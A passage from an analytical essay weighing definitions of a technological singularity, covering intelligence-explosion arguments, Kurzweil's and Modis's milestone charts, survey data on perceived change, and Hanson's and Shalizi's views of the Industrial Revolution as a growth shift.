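Thorstad argues against a stronger claim than the one Cunningham and colleagues test. In the singularity he disputes, the growth of machine intelligence keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks supporters of this claim have not produced the extraordinary evidence he asks for, though he doesn't call such growth physically impossible.

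They can reply by making a weaker claim. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, caused by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This is more plausible than a mind as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's, so it needs less evidence. But Chalmers might not count it as a singularity, because in his reply to commentators he still required a rapid rise to intelligence far above human levels.

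Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research productivity behind Moore's Law fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept the law going only by spending far more. Automated researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves.

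The models already include this difficulty as β. Moore's Law suggests that research effort could grow quickly enough to overcome it. Chip capacity, doubling every two years, doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. That gives an r of about 5, in line with Forethought's figure for hardware. This r includes spending on equipment as well as researchers' time, so it would be lower if AI supplied only the thinking. Still, the example shows that ideas can get much harder to find without pushing r below 1.

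Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a year of progress into about five weeks, so this bottleneck would not prevent an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense. They also cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottleneck from tasks that are hard to automate, though there are no data on which tasks those will be.

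The most worrying bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that, if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence points against an explosion from software alone. Researchers use small experiments to predict how larger systems will behave, so experiments may not need to grow that much. But an idea that works in a small system may fail in a large one, and nobody has settled how often that happens.

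Physical limits would eventually end any explosion. Thorstad points out that the best transistors are only about ten atoms across, and that chips overheat if they draw too much power. Software may be able to improve much more. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts might need about 10^29 calculations to train, whereas a person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24. If those guesses are roughly right, learning can be 100,000 times more efficient, as it is in the brain, and an explosion could continue for a long way before reaching any limit.

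Finally, Thorstad objects that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the things engineers know how to increase. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

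Whether improvement looks steady or exponential depends partly on the scale used to measure it. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has about ten-to-one odds of winning, and one rated 800 points above has about hundred-to-one odds. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning against the same opponent.

A better reply is that the feedback loop can run without any increase in intelligence. If software becomes twice as efficient, companies can run twice as many automated researchers on the same computers. This reply defends the loop but doesn't support Good's conclusion. Chan and colleagues concede that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, so a huge increase in labour could leave the hardest problems unsolved.

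### Why a compiler is not an explosion

Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Live Science that AI is gradually becoming the main way to improve AI. He was not impressed, because using tools to make better tools is "as old as the flint and iron age". In computing, he said, the practice dates back to compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions a machine can run.

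Feedback alone is not a singularity. According to METR's note, some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI's capabilities to its improvement, while others reserve the term for fully autonomous improvement or for growth faster than exponential. The broadest usage describes a process similar to a blacksmith forging a better hammer.

A compiler can even improve itself. If programmers change it to produce faster code and then use it to translate its own source code, the new copy runs faster. But if they translate the same source code again with the faster copy, the result is identical to that copy. The compiler gets faster only once, and people have to think of the next improvement.

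*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a criterion that separates this from an explosion. Each system must help build a successor that is better at making the next improvement, either because it needs less work for a similar gain or because it gets a bigger gain from the same resources. Better compilers have made it easier to write compilers, so they may have done this for a step or two, but progress in compilers has not kept speeding up without more work from people.

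The share of the work that machines do is therefore a poor test. Anthropic reports that AI writes more than 80 percent of its approved code, but for decades compilers have produced nearly all of the instructions that computers run. Rapid progress is also only weak evidence of a strong feedback loop. Leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff each year, and the world's supply of AI chips has been more than tripling each year, so we would expect rapid progress even without such a loop. Much better evidence would be several generations of AI in which gains of the same size came sooner each time, even though the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power had stopped growing.

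The iPhone was not a singularity in this sense, because people still had to design each new model, and earlier models were of little help in doing so.

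## A singularity as a feeling of rapid change

Some people who have never heard of recursive self-improvement use "singularity" to describe the feeling that technology is changing faster than they can follow. In the sentence that introduced the word, Ulam wrote only that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, thinks this wording "strongly hints at an illusion". One word in a paraphrase is weak evidence of an illusion, because Ulam, a mathematician, may have chosen it out of caution.

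A better defence of this view than von Neumann's authority is that how much technological change matters to people depends on whether they, their employers and their governments can keep up with it. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles and nobody notices, life goes on as before, but having more new products and skills than people can absorb disrupts their lives even if the machines are improving at an ordinary pace. On this view a singularity is a time when change comes faster than people can absorb it, and the people living through it are the best judges of whether that is happening.

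This makes the feeling part of the definition. Sceptics instead claim that there is evidence only of the feeling, and that people are mistaking an effect of their perspective for an event. The sceptics could be wrong, for instance if economic records showed growth accelerating regardless of how anyone felt about it, but such records could not refute the definition.

### The view from an exponential curve

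Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that from anywhere on an exponential curve, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". The feeling of being at a critical point is therefore very poor evidence that we are at one.

A little algebra shows why. Let x(t) = x₀ × e^(g×t), where g sets the growth rate. Someone at date s who looks u years ahead compares the future level with the present one:

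x(s + u) ÷ x(s) = e^(g×u)

The date s cancels out, so the comparison is the same at every date. If a quantity doubles every ten years, it grows 32-fold in any fifty-year period. On a chart that runs fifty years in each direction from the present, the whole past lies in the bottom 3 percent of the height and the future looks like a wall. The chart would have the same shape whether it was drawn in 1926 or 2026.

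Kurzweil has written that we are near the "knee" of the curve, where growth starts to look explosive, but an exponential has no knee because it grows by the same percentage in each unit of time. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) drew a single exponential on four different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

Seth's point doesn't apply to hyperbolic growth. If x = 1 ÷ (T − t), where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity, the same comparison gives (T − s) ÷ (T − s − u), and s no longer cancels. With a hundred years left, x grows by 11 percent over the next ten years, and with twenty years left it grows by 100 percent. People on such a curve could discover that their position was unusual by measuring the percentage growth rate. So the argument rules out how steep the curve looks as evidence, but not a measured rise in the growth rate.

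### Why milestones crowd towards the present

Kurzweil's best-known picture of acceleration, *Countdown to Singularity*, plots major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The events fall close to a straight line. Agriculture came several thousand years before the wheel, but the telephone came only a few decades before the computer.

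Kurzweil (2006) recalls that critics accused him of picking events that fitted the line. He answered by plotting fourteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, and found that their events also fitted the line. Most of the compilers weren't discussing acceleration.

The line on Kurzweil's chart implies more than he wanted, since it makes the rate of events infinite on the day the chart is drawn. If the wait for the next event is always a fixed fraction of the time before the present, the rate of events is proportional to 1 ÷ (years before the present). That is a hyperbola, and *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* treats it as one. It reaches infinity at zero years before the present.

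The journalist Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, a post for the *Washington Monthly*, noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before it was published. He extended the line to the previous month, which implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that extending a line on such axes is invalid because they can't show the future, and that the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past. He is right about the axes, but that means the chart can't support any date for a singularity. It also remains odd that a pattern should hold for billions of years and fail in the last thirty.

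Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, calls the singularity a "traveling mirage" in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay first posted on The Technium in 2006. He argues that a chart of this kind points to "now" whenever someone draws it. People drawing one in 1800 or when radio was invented would have concluded that the singularity was happening in their own time.

Kelly is only half right. The horizontal axis runs from 1,000 years ago to 100, 10, 1 and a tenth of a year, so a line that slopes down along it can only head towards the present. But the axes don't make the line slope. If a milestone had arrived every ten years, the wait between milestones would be the same at every date and the line would be flat. Something else must make the intervals shrink, and it must also do so on a chart made in 1800.

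In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that memory may explain why change seems to accelerate. He first set out his own pattern of major developments, each about half as far from an end point of 2040 as the one before. Counting in human lifetimes of 80 years, he placed the spread of modern humans from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, the bow and arrow 256, agriculture 128 and writing 64. The pattern continued to the personal computer and the World Wide Web, half a lifetime before 2040. He put the error in each date at not much more than 10 percent.

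He then gave reasons to doubt the pattern. He was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see the end point, so he might have noticed the events that fitted and ignored the rest. He also suspected that people and history books give equal space to periods that double in length the further back they go. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would get as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago, and most of the older ones would be left out.

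A hypothetical history shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose events of equal importance have happened every ten years for the last 10,240 years, and a historian remembers one event from each doubling of the time before the present. The table lists some of the events the historian remembers.

| Years before the present | Wait for the next event, full record (years) | Wait for the next event on the historian's list (years) |
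|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 10 | 5,120 |
| 2,560 | 10 | 1,280 |
| 640 | 10 | 320 |
| 160 | 10 | 80 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 |

On Kurzweil's axes, the last column gives a perfect downward line, although nothing in this history sped up. A historian using the same rule five centuries earlier would have got the same line, ending in that historian's own time. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who notes printing in Europe in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the dates would converge on about 1540.

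Kurzweil's use of fourteen lists doesn't prevent this effect. Even if their compilers had no opinion about acceleration, they all looked back from roughly the same point in time. People also extend such lists by adding recent events. In Manhattan Metric's *The Singularity is Coming*, a former Apple employee remembers an internal slide of the company's major advances that once ended with the switch to Intel processors and later ended with the iPhone.

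But Schmidhuber imagines the historian of 1525 rather than citing a real one. A proper test would be to collect lists that people compiled in different centuries and check whether the events in each get closer together towards the date it was written.

### Modis's criticism of the data

The fourteen lists were also less independent than they looked. Modis had collected them for two earlier articles, and he complained about how Kurzweil used them. One list had reached Modis without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve heavily influenced both of these lists. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth "independent" list by averaging thirteen of the others.

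Modis has continued to study milestones, and at one point he wondered whether there had been any acceleration at all. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls someone telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the internet. He asked whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, or whether anyone will in a thousand years. He wrote that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern.

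He now thinks the explanation goes too far, because people should still remember the few most important events. His results depend largely on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, and he doubts that people have forgotten anything equally important in so short a time.

His method weakens this reply. He sorted 128 events into time bins that get geometrically wider towards the past, and used the clusters to date fourteen "canonical" milestones. In a second version with 56 events, each occupied bin supplied one milestone, which is close to Schmidhuber's rule for memory. As long as few bins are empty, the milestones will crowd towards the present whatever happened in history. One of his four main lists also came from ChatGPT, which was trained on the writing of our own time.

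Forecasts are a better check, since nobody can have forgotten an event that hasn't happened yet. Modis reports in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His own S-shaped curve put the next one in about 2033. He has since decided that it came in 2023, with AI, about ten years earlier than he forecast.

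Whether a forecast like these came true depends heavily on who is judging. The iPhone's App Store opened in 2008, so anyone who considers the smartphone as important as the internet could count the first of those three forecasts as a success. A more extreme forecast is less open to interpretation. Modis calculated in 2012 that if the exponential pattern continued, 2025 alone would contain more milestones than the entire twentieth century, and even a very generous judge would have trouble finding that many.

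None of this proves that all acceleration in history is an illusion. The memory argument undermines lists of milestones as evidence of acceleration, but not counts of people, chips or output. For example, the growth rate of the world's population rose over thousands of years and then fell, and population estimates don't depend on which inventions people find memorable.

### A date from human attention

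In 2026 the programmer Cam Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, published a half-joking calculation that gives the sceptics' claim a new form. He took five measures connected with AI and tried to fit each with a hyperbola:

x(t) = k ÷ (T − t) + c

T is the date at which the curve goes to infinity, and k and c adjust the curve to each series. When T is very distant, the curve is almost straight over the years the data cover. Pedersen therefore tried many values of T for each series and looked for one that fitted better than both earlier and later dates. If the fit kept improving as T moved further away, a straight line described the series better and the series contained no singularity.

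Only one of the five had such a best date, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, meaning abilities that appear in a system without anyone planning them. The date fell on a Tuesday in 2034. When he dropped this series, the date moved to the edge of the range he searched, but dropping any other series didn't change it. A reader later found errors in three of the exam scores, and correcting them left the date the same to the millisecond.

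Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while people are getting excited about them at an accelerating rate. The papers record researchers noticing and naming new behaviour, so he reads the curve as a measure of human attention. He takes T to be the time when AI surprises people faster than they can process, and people can no longer make coherent collective decisions about machines.

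The other four series had little chance of showing anything else, so the result is weak support for the view that the singularity is a matter of perception, though it will appeal to people who hold that view.

| Series | Weakness as a test for a singularity |
|---|---|
| Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models | No system can score above 100 percent, so the series has to flatten |
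| Amount of text a model handles per dollar | Pedersen took logarithms first, which turn exponential growth into a straight line |
| Time between major model releases | Someone has to decide which releases are major |
| Share of code that AI writes | There are only two data points, and a hyperbola can pass through any two |
| Papers about emergent behaviour | The count rises if the word becomes fashionable |

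Pedersen acknowledges several of these weaknesses, including the ceiling on the exam and the two lone data points. A more serious problem is that he compared hyperbolas only with straight lines, although the number of papers may be growing exponentially. Exponential growth also bends upwards, so it too would produce a best date. The slope of an exponential grows at a rate of g, and the slope of his hyperbola grows at a rate of 2 ÷ (T − t), so the two bend alike when T − t is 2 ÷ g. For a series that doubles every two years, g is about 0.35, so his method would find a "singularity" roughly six years after the middle of the data, although such a series never reaches infinity.

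Not all measures of capability follow straight lines, either. Pedersen left out METR's time horizon for software tasks. One LessWrong post claimed that a hyperbola fits that series better than an exponential does, and another, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, finds a serious error in the claim. On either curve, the time horizon grows by more each year.

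His evidence that society is already failing to keep up is mixed too. He reports that American employers announced 1.1 million layoffs in 2025 and cited AI for more than 55,000 of them, or about 5 percent, which hardly shows a labour market "snapping". He also notes that the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. This is more relevant because it concerns how quickly an institution can act, not how people feel.

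### Whether people feel that change is speeding up

If the feeling of rapid change had been growing, surveys should show it. Since 1979, American interviewers have asked adults whether they agree that science makes our way of life change too fast. The first two rows below come from the National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2018), and the others from the National Science Foundation's *U.S. adults who agree that science makes our way of life change too fast*.

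| Year | Adults interviewed | Agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,635 | 53 |
| 1990 | 2,005 | 37 |
| 2004 | 2,025 | 33 |
| 2006 | 1,864 | 44 |
| 2008 | 2,021 | 46 |
| 2010 | 1,434 | 51 |
| 2012 | 2,256 | 42 |
| 2014 | 2,130 | 52 |
| 2022 | 1,235 | 47 |

Agreement has not risen steadily. Americans were more likely to agree in 1979, before most of them had used a computer, than in 2022. The jump between 2004 and 2006 is probably partly due to the question moving to a different survey. The swings after 2008 are larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size, but new technology seems unlikely to explain why agreement rose by 2010, fell in 2012 and rose again by 2014.

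The question is an imperfect measure, because "too fast" mixes speed with disapproval. Someone who enjoys rapid change would disagree with the statement. This may partly explain why answers differ so much between groups. In 2018, 67 percent of adults without a high-school diploma agreed, compared with 36 percent of those with a bachelor's degree, according to the National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2020). The groups were small (137 and 232 people), but the 31-point gap is much bigger than the 20-point range in national figures since 1979.

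Psychologists have studied a related feeling, that time itself goes faster. In 2005 Marc Wittmann and Sandra Lehnhoff asked about 500 Austrians and Germans how fast the past ten years had passed for them. Older people tended to say the decade had passed faster. *Memory encoding for new information, not autobiographical memory load*, a more recent study, lists similar results from the Netherlands, New Zealand, Japan and French-speaking Canada.

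The effect depends on the length of time people are asked about. Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Time Perspective and Emotion Regulation as Predictors of Age-Related Subjective Passage of Time*, found it for the past ten years but not for the last year, month or week. Di Crosta and La Malva (2017), in *Experience Sampling Methodology reveals similarities*, call the research contradictory. They discuss a study that used smartphones to question 15 younger and 14 older adults at different moments of the day, and found that the two groups experienced time in similar ways. *Experiences of distortions to the passage of time* found that during the pandemic in Argentina, the young even reported faster days and weeks than the elderly did. The difference was reliable but small, as the published test statistics imply that age group accounted for at most about 2 percent of the variation in how fast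 people said the day had gone.

These findings are about age, so they don't show whether life feels faster now than it did to people of the same age in 1960. Wittmann and colleagues found that people with more routine in their lives felt the last decade had passed more quickly, which fits the theory that new experiences make a period seem longer in memory. If that theory is right, a decade full of new things should seem long when people look back on it, and someone who says the last ten years flew by may be reporting how little was new in them.

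### If a singularity felt ordinary

The feeling could also be missing when the change is real. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman argued that people get used to almost anything, so that amazement that AI can write a beautiful paragraph very soon turns into wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he wrote, meaning the minimum everyone expects.

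Altman asks readers to imagine being told in 2020 that something close to artificial general intelligence would exist by 2025. It would have sounded far stranger than those five years turned out to be. He expects the 2030s to go the same way, with great changes that seem "impressive but manageable" to the people living through them, who will still love their families and swim in lakes. He also describes progress as a curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Altman uses this picture to explain why a singularity would feel calm, while Seth uses the same picture to explain why we shouldn't believe in one just because the future looks steep.

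Kelly goes further and claims that nobody can perceive such a transition from within it. Language changed our ancestors completely, he argues, but no one at the time noticed that people had started talking. His example works because language presumably took many generations to develop. It is less convincing for a change within one lifetime, since adults can remember how they lived before it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that people have found ways to mostly ignore AI rather than adapting to it. He thinks they take the easy benefits without noticing how much more they could be getting from it, and says even he hasn't had time to work out everything the latest models can do. If he is right, people are calm because they aren't paying attention, and that calm could end abruptly when AI affects something they can't ignore.

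Altman has a commercial interest in persuading the public that enormous change will be comfortable. His argument is still plausible, but it weakens the case for citing the feeling of rapid change as evidence. If ordinary-seeming days are no evidence either way, as in Bostrom's comparison with a fall into a black hole, then extraordinary-seeming days can't be evidence either, because the probabilities of the two kinds of day add up to 100 percent. It would therefore be inconsistent to dismiss calm as habituation but count excitement as evidence.

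### What the feeling is worth

In the surveys, between 33 and 53 percent of American adults agreed that life was changing too fast, in years when almost no one believes a singularity was happening. This puts a rough limit on how strongly the feeling can count as evidence of one. If everyone would agree during a real singularity, then at the 2022 figure of 47 percent, one person's agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 100 ÷ 47, or about 2.1. That would raise a starting probability of 1 percent to about 2 percent. If only 60 percent of people felt the change because the rest had become used to it, the ratio would fall to about 1.3, and below 47 percent the feeling would count slightly against a singularity.

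Asking more people adds limited evidence when they have read the same headlines, because their answers aren't independent. If agreement rose to 90 percent and stayed there for years, that would be new and need explaining, but either machines or alarming news coverage could be the cause.

The feeling works less well as a definition. If a singularity consists in how change seems to someone, then anyone who sincerely reports one is right, and no observation of the world could show otherwise. Two people arguing over whether it has begun would not be disagreeing, since each would be describing a private experience. Requiring that a majority have the feeling doesn't help, because by the survey question the United States would have been in a singularity in 1979, out of it in 1990, back in by 2010, out in 2012 and in again in 2014.

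People's ability to keep up with change should be measured by something better than how they feel. One could compare how long legislators take to regulate a new technology, or how long workers take to retrain, with how soon the rules or skills go out of date. This comparison could show that a person's feeling of being overwhelmed, or of calm, was mistaken.

Under the feeling definition, the iPhone was a singularity for anyone it made dizzy and an ordinary product for everyone else, and neither group could be wrong. Agreement in the surveys rose only from 44 percent in the year before the iPhone's release to 46 percent in the year after, a difference that chance could easily explain.

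## Whether the Industrial Revolution was already a singularity

One definition of a singularity is a change as large as the arrival of farming or industry, regardless of what caused it, how fast it felt, or whether anyone noticed. The Industrial Revolution automatically meets this definition because it is one of the two events that set the standard. It is more interesting to ask whether it also qualifies under definitions that don't use it as a benchmark.

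### Shalizi's checklist

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued that the singularity has already happened and that people call it the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century. He wrote that "It was over by the close of 1918." He introduced this as a "semi-crank pet notion", but he supported it with a list of six things that people expect of a singularity, and he thinks the nineteenth century had all of them.

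The first is technology that grows exponentially, yet so unpredictably that even geniuses can't forecast it far ahead. Exponential growth is too common to be much evidence that the Industrial Revolution was a singularity. Failed forecasts are better evidence, at least for Vinge's kind of singularity, and the leading economists of the period made several.

The second item is a massive and disorienting transformation of human life, and the third is the end of age-old limits of space and time, presumably through railways, steamships and the telegraph. Both are claims about the size of the change, and the second item comes close to Kurzweil's definition. Few historians would dispute them. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, points out that people in rich countries now struggle to see why anyone would pray for daily bread, though the prayer made perfect sense to most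 people in every earlier generation.

Shalizi's fourth item, an embrace of the fusion of humans and machines, is weaker, and he gives no example of it. A mill worker who had to keep pace with a loom was in some sense part of a machine, but only during working hours, and Kurzweil means something more permanent.

The fifth item stands in for superintelligence. Shalizi says the nineteenth century created vast, inhuman systems for processing information, namely markets and modern bureaucracies, and the sixth item is their drive to expand and absorb more of the world. A market combines more information than any one person could, but Shalizi says these systems are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", so they are not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Steam engines created a feedback loop by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but people still had to design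 every improvement to the engine, so this was not Good's intelligence explosion either.

The Industrial Revolution therefore has the size and some of the unpredictability of a singularity, but not the superhuman mind or the infinite growth. Its end date is also debatable. The economic historian Brad DeLong takes up Shalizi's claim but divides the change into two stages. The first, from 1750 to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and the second, from 1870 to 2010, set the patterns of modern life. The iPhone appeared almost ninety years after the singularity ended by Shalizi's dates, but near the end of the singularity by DeLong's.

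### Hanson's growth modes

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson treats a singularity as a sudden switch of the world economy to much faster growth, and says the Industrial Revolution clearly qualifies. He describes history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace.

He set out the method in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised in 2000. He took 54 estimates of world output, running from two million BCE to the present, and looked for a sum of exponentials that matched them:

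output = A₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each term represents one mode, where D is its doubling time and A is its size at the date chosen as t = 0. In the Stone Age the slowest term is by far the largest, so total output grows at its pace. A faster term starts out too small to affect the total but eventually overtakes the slower one, and the total then grows at the faster pace. Hanson chose the values that minimized the errors in the logarithm of output, so that a 10 percent error counts the same in 5000 BCE as in 1990.

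The table gives the rounded figures from his article. The annual growth rates follow from the doubling times.

| Era | Time for output to double | Growth (% a year) | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | 0.0003 | not given | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 0.08 | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7 | about 60 times | 10 so far |

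Hanson argued that if another switch resembled the last two, growth would speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold, and the economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". The industrial era has already lasted more doublings than either earlier era, which would make the next switch overdue. He also made a comparison with the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and this would put the switch no later than about 2075. He thought the most likely cause was machines that could do most human mental work, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Such machines would not have to be smarter than people, so his forecast doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

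The article's range of a week to a month doesn't quite match its own figures. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives doubling times of about three weeks and three months. Getting roughly a week to a month requires starting from 6.3 years, the doubling time of industry in a second version of Hanson's model.

That version lets the old and new economies affect each other. It replaces the sum of two terms x and y with

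output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and a smaller one more gradual. Hanson's best fit had a = 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for the same land and labour, and a = 0.094 for industry, which helped farming as well as replacing it. The switch to industry was so gradual that the new mode would not match the old one until 2020. The formula then implies that world output grows by about 5.7 percent a year in 2020 and faster after that. Actual growth has been 3 to 4 percent in most years since the 1960s, which counts against this version, although Hanson preferred it. He had warned that its dates were less reliable than its growth rates.

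### How much the pattern can support

Two switches are very few to extrapolate from, and Hanson's estimates changed with the model and the data. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, where he first announced the idea in June 1998, he estimated that the next doubling time would be between one month and four years. The version that lets the economies interact gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, a range based on three jumps, including the one from animal brains to human hunters. The longest estimate is about 160 times the shortest. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, and he was right to be so cautious.

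The early data are also too thin to show that growth was steady. Hanson used two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE: about 10,000 individuals two million years ago and half a million about 750,000 years ago. Almost any two or three points will lie near some exponential curve. The geneticists and anthropologists who supplied the figures claimed only that they could not reject exponential growth. DeLong's output figures for later millennia have the same weakness as Roodman's, because they come largely from population estimates.

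Growth may also have accelerated smoothly, without separate modes. Hanson's sum of four exponentials fit the data with an average error of 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for a simple hyperbola. But the sum has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has two or three, so we would expect the sum to fit better either way. To match the data, Hanson also needed an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found difficult to interpret. Doubling times of 860, 58 and 15 years look at least as much like continuous acceleration as like a jump from one steady pace to another. Roodman's curve, which allows for chance, is a fairer comparison than the simple hyperbola. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, thinks nobody disputes that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been by far the fastest, but that either smooth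 acceleration or separate modes could explain it.

The two readings are less different than they seem if the series of modes never ends. Suppose every era lasts ten doublings and runs 60 times faster than the one before. The industrial era then lasts 150 years, the next two and a half years and the one after that about 15 days, and infinitely many eras fit into less than 153 years. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* objects to constant jumps for this reason. It suggests that each jump is a quarter the size of the last, from 250 to 60 to 15, which would make the next economy double every year. The essay calls part of this reasoning "a shot in the dark", and two jumps are too few to show whether the third will be smaller.

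These objections don't refute a weaker conclusion. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that even someone who trusts none of the models should give some probability to another acceleration, because growth has become much faster over the course of history. That is a reason not to dismiss the possibility, but it doesn't show when growth would accelerate or how quickly the economy would then double.

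### Placing the smartphone and electricity on the same scale

Hanson's scale includes nothing smaller than a new growth mode. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that no particular technology had much visible effect on world growth from 1950 to 2003. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes a scale with more steps, drawing on comparisons from economic history to make the phrase "transformative AI" less vague.

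They require a change to be practically irreversible at every level, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Removing electricity now, for example, would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. But an irreversible change isn't necessarily important. They also give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which has survived since the 1870s although people now commonly think other layouts would be better.

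Changes at the middle level are broader than those at the lowest. Electricity changed almost every part of life, whereas nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare. General-purpose technologies are the standard examples of the middle level, and a key sign of it is a general rise in productivity. Changes at the top level are more extreme. They must radically alter the measures people use for human progress and well-being, or reverse a trend that had seemed permanent.

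The table applies these criteria. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not place the smartphone, so its row is an inference.

| Change | Practically irreversible? | Broad? | Extreme across society? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No, mainly war and international relations | No | Narrowly transformative |
| Smartphone | Probably | Partly, since it reaches much of daily life but has brought no general rise in productivity | No | Narrowly transformative |
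| Electricity | Yes | Yes | No | Transformative |
| Industrial Revolution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Radically transformative |

The smartphone might belong at the middle level if we measured hours of use rather than productivity. Neither it nor electricity could reach the top level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no agreed case of a single technology that did. Even the case for steam power is disputed, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions both seem to have come from clusters of inventions combined with social change.

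It is therefore a little unfair to compare the iPhone, a single product, with the century of products that made up the Industrial Revolution. A fairer comparison would use the group of technologies the phone belongs to. They take from earlier writers a list of five technological transformations since 1770, the latest of which is the convergence of computers and telecommunications that began around 1980. The smartphone fits that description rather well, but they don't rank any of the later transformations on the list with the Industrial Revolution.

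### How slowly it showed in the figures

On a chart covering four thousand years, world output turns sharply upwards at the Industrial Revolution, but the turn is hard to find in year-by-year figures for Britain, where the revolution began.

Historians once thought that the British economy grew much faster during the Industrial Revolution than later estimates suggest. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per head rose by 87 percent between 1760 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts's later figures imply a rise of about 29 percent, by Wrigley's calculation. Crafts estimated that output per head hardly grew from 1760 to 1780, then grew by 0.35 percent a year until 1801 and by 0.52 percent a year until 1831. In *British Industrialization Before 1841*, Knick Harley found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates implied.

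Stephen Broadberry and colleagues have since produced annual estimates back to 1270. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) divided the series into periods and calculated the trend in each. Apart from a jump in income at the Black Death, the trends were as follows.

| Period | Growth of output per head (% a year) | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1270–1663 | 0.03 | about 2,300 |
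| 1663–1707 | 0.84 | 83 |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 | 257 |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03 | 68 |

The third period includes James Watt's steam engine and the first cotton mills, yet output per head grew only a third as fast as it had in the late seventeenth century. An observer in 1822 with the whole modern data series would have mistaken the late seventeenth century for the more revolutionary period.

The figures also vary so much from year to year that the result depends on the method. When Crafts and Mills used a trend that can bend at any date, the margin of error was typically about 0.8 percentage points, and no change in the growth rate was statistically significant by the usual standards. They prefer the straight-line trends in the table, which do show a significant acceleration after 1822. But they chose the dates of the breaks by eye, starting from historians' accounts, which people living through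 a break don't have.

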